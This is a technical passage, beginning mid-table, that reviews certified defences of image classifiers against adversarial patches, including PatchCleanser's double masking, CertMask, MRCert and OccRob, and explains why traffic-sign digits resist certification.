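| ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 s |
| ViT-S, about the same size | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 s |
| ViT-B | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 s |
| ViT-B, every tenth strip only | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 s |

An undefended ResNet-50 takes 0.67 seconds and scores 76.1%. Widening the strips to 37 pixels raised ViT-B's clean accuracy to 73.2% but left its certified accuracy at 38.2%. Each vote used more of the image, but the patch could change 68 votes instead of 50.

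### Double masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) took the opposite approach, hiding a small part of the image and keeping the rest. If a mask covers the whole patch, the classifier sees none of the patch's pixels. Since the patch's location is unknown, the set of masks must include one that covers the whole patch wherever it is. For a patch s pixels wide, if each mask starts t pixels after the previous one, the masks must be at least s + t − 1 pixels wide to guarantee this.

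For a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image, with six mask positions in each direction, the method uses a step of 33 pixels and masks 64 pixels wide. The masks start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. A patch spanning columns 40 to 71 therefore falls within the columns covered by the second mask, 33 to 96. Using the same six positions vertically gives 36 masks, at least one of which covers the patch wherever it is.

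The defended classifier then works in up to three steps:

1. It classifies the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each answer that differs from the majority, keeps that answer's mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks as a second one. If all the two-mask answers match the minority answer, it returns that answer.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

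To certify a clean photograph, Xiang and colleagues classify it under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. If every answer is correct, no patch of the stated size can cause an error.

The proof shows that none of the three steps can return a wrong answer. Suppose someone adds a patch, and call the mask that covers it K. With K applied to both, the patched and clean photographs are identical, so the classifier's answer is correct. The first step therefore cannot end in a unanimous wrong answer. The second step cannot return a wrong minority answer, because K is among the second masks. Applying K leaves a clean photograph under two masks, which the classifier labels correctly, so the answers do not all agree on the wrong label. The third step could return a wrong answer only if the majority were wrong. In that case, the correct answer under K would be in the minority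 and all of its two-mask answers would be correct, so the second step would already have returned it.

Thirty-six masks form 630 pairs, so certifying an image takes 666 evaluations, including the 36 single masks. Classifying an image takes only 36 if the predictions match, and more if they don't. With ViT-B, this took an average of 672 milliseconds per image on one graphics card. A faster version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 44.3% instead of 62.2%, because fewer masks have to be larger to leave no gaps. *PatchCURE* (2023) reduces the computation by applying the masks to a network's intermediate features, so the earlier layers run only once. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to multi-label classifiers.

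### The best figures on ImageNet

In 2021, PatchCleanser reached a certified accuracy of 62.1% against patches covering 2% of the image, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier method. PatchCleanser's clean accuracy was 83.9%, less than one percentage point below that of the same transformer without a defence. Its two masks leave at least 84% of the image visible, which explains much of its advantage over methods that use strips.

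CertMask, the method of Lyu and colleagues, has the highest figures published in 2025 or 2026, with a certified accuracy of 75.5% and a clean accuracy of 84.5% for the same patch size. It uses a single round of masks, arranged so that six of them cover each possible patch. If the predictions for the masked images disagree and one class has exactly six votes, CertMask returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority prediction.

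However, the theorems in the paper prove only that the masks cover the patch, not that this vote gives the correct answer. By the paper's formula, a 32-pixel patch and the 48-pixel masks used in this test require 1,176 masks. Suppose a patch leaves seven answers correct, the six from the masks that cover it and one more, and changes the other 1,169 to the same wrong class. No class has exactly six votes, so the wrong majority wins. The theorems do not rule out such a patch, so 75.5% is not a proven lower bound, unlike PatchCleanser's 62.1%. The single round also needs more evaluations here than double masking, which needs 666.

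The next-best result that Lyu and colleagues cite does rely on the double-masking proof. It comes from a 2023 method that trains the classifier on especially harmful masks, with 64.9% certified accuracy and 82.4% clean accuracy. In a more recent comparison in *MRCert* (2026), Zhou, Wei and colleagues measured 53.4% certified accuracy and 81.4% clean accuracy for PatchCURE, which gives up some certified accuracy for speed.

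### Images that may already contain a patch

These percentages describe clean test photographs with known labels. A camera in use supplies images without labels, and some of them may already contain a patch. The two-mask check can be run on such an image with the classifier's own prediction in place of the label. Zhou and colleagues prove that the check always fails on a patched version of a certified photograph if the patch has caused a wrong prediction, because the mask that covers the patch restores the correct prediction, which differs from the one for the unmasked image.

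Zhou and colleagues' method, MRCert, checks combinations of up to four masks, because certifying a patched image means allowing for a second patch on top of the first. For 32-pixel patches on ImageNet, 39.5% of clean photographs received an ordinary certificate with the correct label. Only 15.6% met the stronger condition that every patched version would also receive a certificate. Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 photographs with real patches 16 pixels wide. Among the images that fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert gave 35.1% the correct label and a certificate, while PatchCURE could certify none.

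Guaranteeing a warning is easier than guaranteeing a correct label. Xiang and colleagues tested Minority Reports, an earlier defence that raises an alarm when predictions on masked copies of an image disagree, and reached a certified accuracy of 74.3% on ImageNet under this weaker definition. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that its detection method certified almost all the images it classified correctly, in tests that included ImageNet and German traffic signs. But an attacker can trigger an alarm at any sign by putting a sticker on it, so such a system is little use in a car with no driver to take over.

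### Exact verification of small networks

Exact verification analyses the network's internal arithmetic, whereas voting and masking treat the network as a black box. *OccRob* (2023) applies exact verification to occluders and small networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. When it is known which case applies to each unit, the whole network reduces to a linear function, which is easy to analyse.

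OccRob represents the occluder's effect as extra network layers and passes the combined network to Marabou, a program that searches for an occluder, within a stated range of sizes and colours, that changes the network's classification. Marabou either finds one or proves that none exists. This is more informative than double masking, where a failed check does not show whether a harmful patch exists.

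The number of cases to check limits the scale of verification. If 100 units could each be active or inactive, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and the first layer of ResNet-50 alone has about 800,000 units for a 224×224 image. Marabou can rule out many combinations at once, but some searches still run out of time, and OccRob tested only 30 images from each of two datasets.

An alternative that takes less computation tracks ranges of possible values through the network, but these ranges tend to become too wide to prove much. Levine and Feizi report that this method certified 30.3% of CIFAR-10 images against 5×5 patches, compared with 57.6% for strip voting.

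### Larger, longer and additional patches

A certificate for a 2% patch does not apply to anything bigger. The emoji in the earlier example covers 6.25% of its 64×64 crop, about three times as much. When Xiang and colleagues enlarged the patch on ImageNet from 32 to 64 pixels, or about 8% of the image, certified accuracy fell from 62.1% to 46.1%. At 112 pixels, a quarter of the image, it was 20.5%. Overestimating the patch size is safer than underestimating it, because a defense prepared for 64 pixels keeps its 46.1% certified accuracy if the real patch is smaller, and preparing for the larger size hardly changes clean accuracy.

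Shape matters as well as area. A strip of tape 5 pixels wide and 100 long covers 1% of a 224×224 image, but it doesn't fit inside a 22×22 square of about the same area. Xiang and colleagues used masks of six shapes to cover every possible rectangle with an area of up to 1% of the image. On 500 test images, covering all these rectangles lowered certified accuracy to 49.8%, from 68.2% for squares alone.

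Certified accuracy was lower against two separate patches of 1% each (45.8%) than against a single patch of 2% (63.2%). With two patches, the check has to cover combinations of up to four masks, and a set of 36 masks would give 66,711 combinations. Bayzidi and colleagues tested layouts of up to five stickers on German signs, covering about 20% of the sign, which is far more than any of these guarantees cover.

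The proofs also assume that nothing outside the patch changes, so they do not cover a shadow the sticker casts on the rest of the sign. Levine and Feizi tested their defence against faint changes to the whole image, for which it offers no guarantee, and found it somewhat less accurate than an undefended network.

### Why the 30 sign resists certification

Two photographs, one of a 30 sign and one of an 80 sign, might be identical except for the first digit. If a patch is large enough to cover that digit, someone can make the two images identical by placing the same grey square over it in both. A classifier gives identical images the same answer, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. Therefore, whatever the defence, at most one of the two photographs can have a certificate, or at most one of three if there is a matching 20 sign. A classifier could keep its certificates for 30 signs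 by answering "30" whenever the digit is hidden, but it would lose those for 80 and 20 signs.

The patch could also contain a printed 8. A certificate that the classifier's output stays "30" would then guarantee the wrong answer, as the robustness proof for Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST classifier did for some edited digits.

Real photographs also differ in lighting and background, so a classifier could in principle tell two covered signs apart, but only by relying on details unrelated to the speed limit.

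Double masking can fail even when the patch is too small to cover the digit, because the masks are larger than the patch. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested it on 2,000 images of German signs at 32×32 pixels, with 5×5 patches and 9×9 masks. At that resolution, the 3 in the earlier example fills a box of 7×10 pixels. The patch can hide 36% of the box, but one mask can hide 90% and two can hide all of it. A small CNN misclassified about 3% of images when a mask was at the border, but 50–59% with any of the four central masks. Its certified accuracy was 1.7%, and none of the 651 speed limit signs was certified.

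Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs covered by pairs of the same masks, choosing central masks more often. This raised the small CNN's certified accuracy to 53.5%. For ResNet-50, tested at a higher resolution with a patch of the same relative size, certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The training also helped against actual patches optimised to fool the undefended network. ResNet-50 without this training scored 76.6% undefended and 74.6% with the defence, because the masks caused errors. With the training, the defended network scored 85.7%.

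It is unclear how much of this gain came from the speed limit signs, because Saxena and colleagues do not give separate figures for them after the new training. These signs make up about a third of the test images, so a certified accuracy of 60.0% would be possible even if none of them were certified.

A less demanding certificate may suit such signs better. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows how to certify that the correct class stays among the classifier's top k answers. If a patch can hide the first digit, guaranteeing this for the 20, 30 and 80 signs all requires a k of at least three, and more if the labels also include 50, 60 and 70. A car could then identify the sign as a speed limit, but not tell which one.
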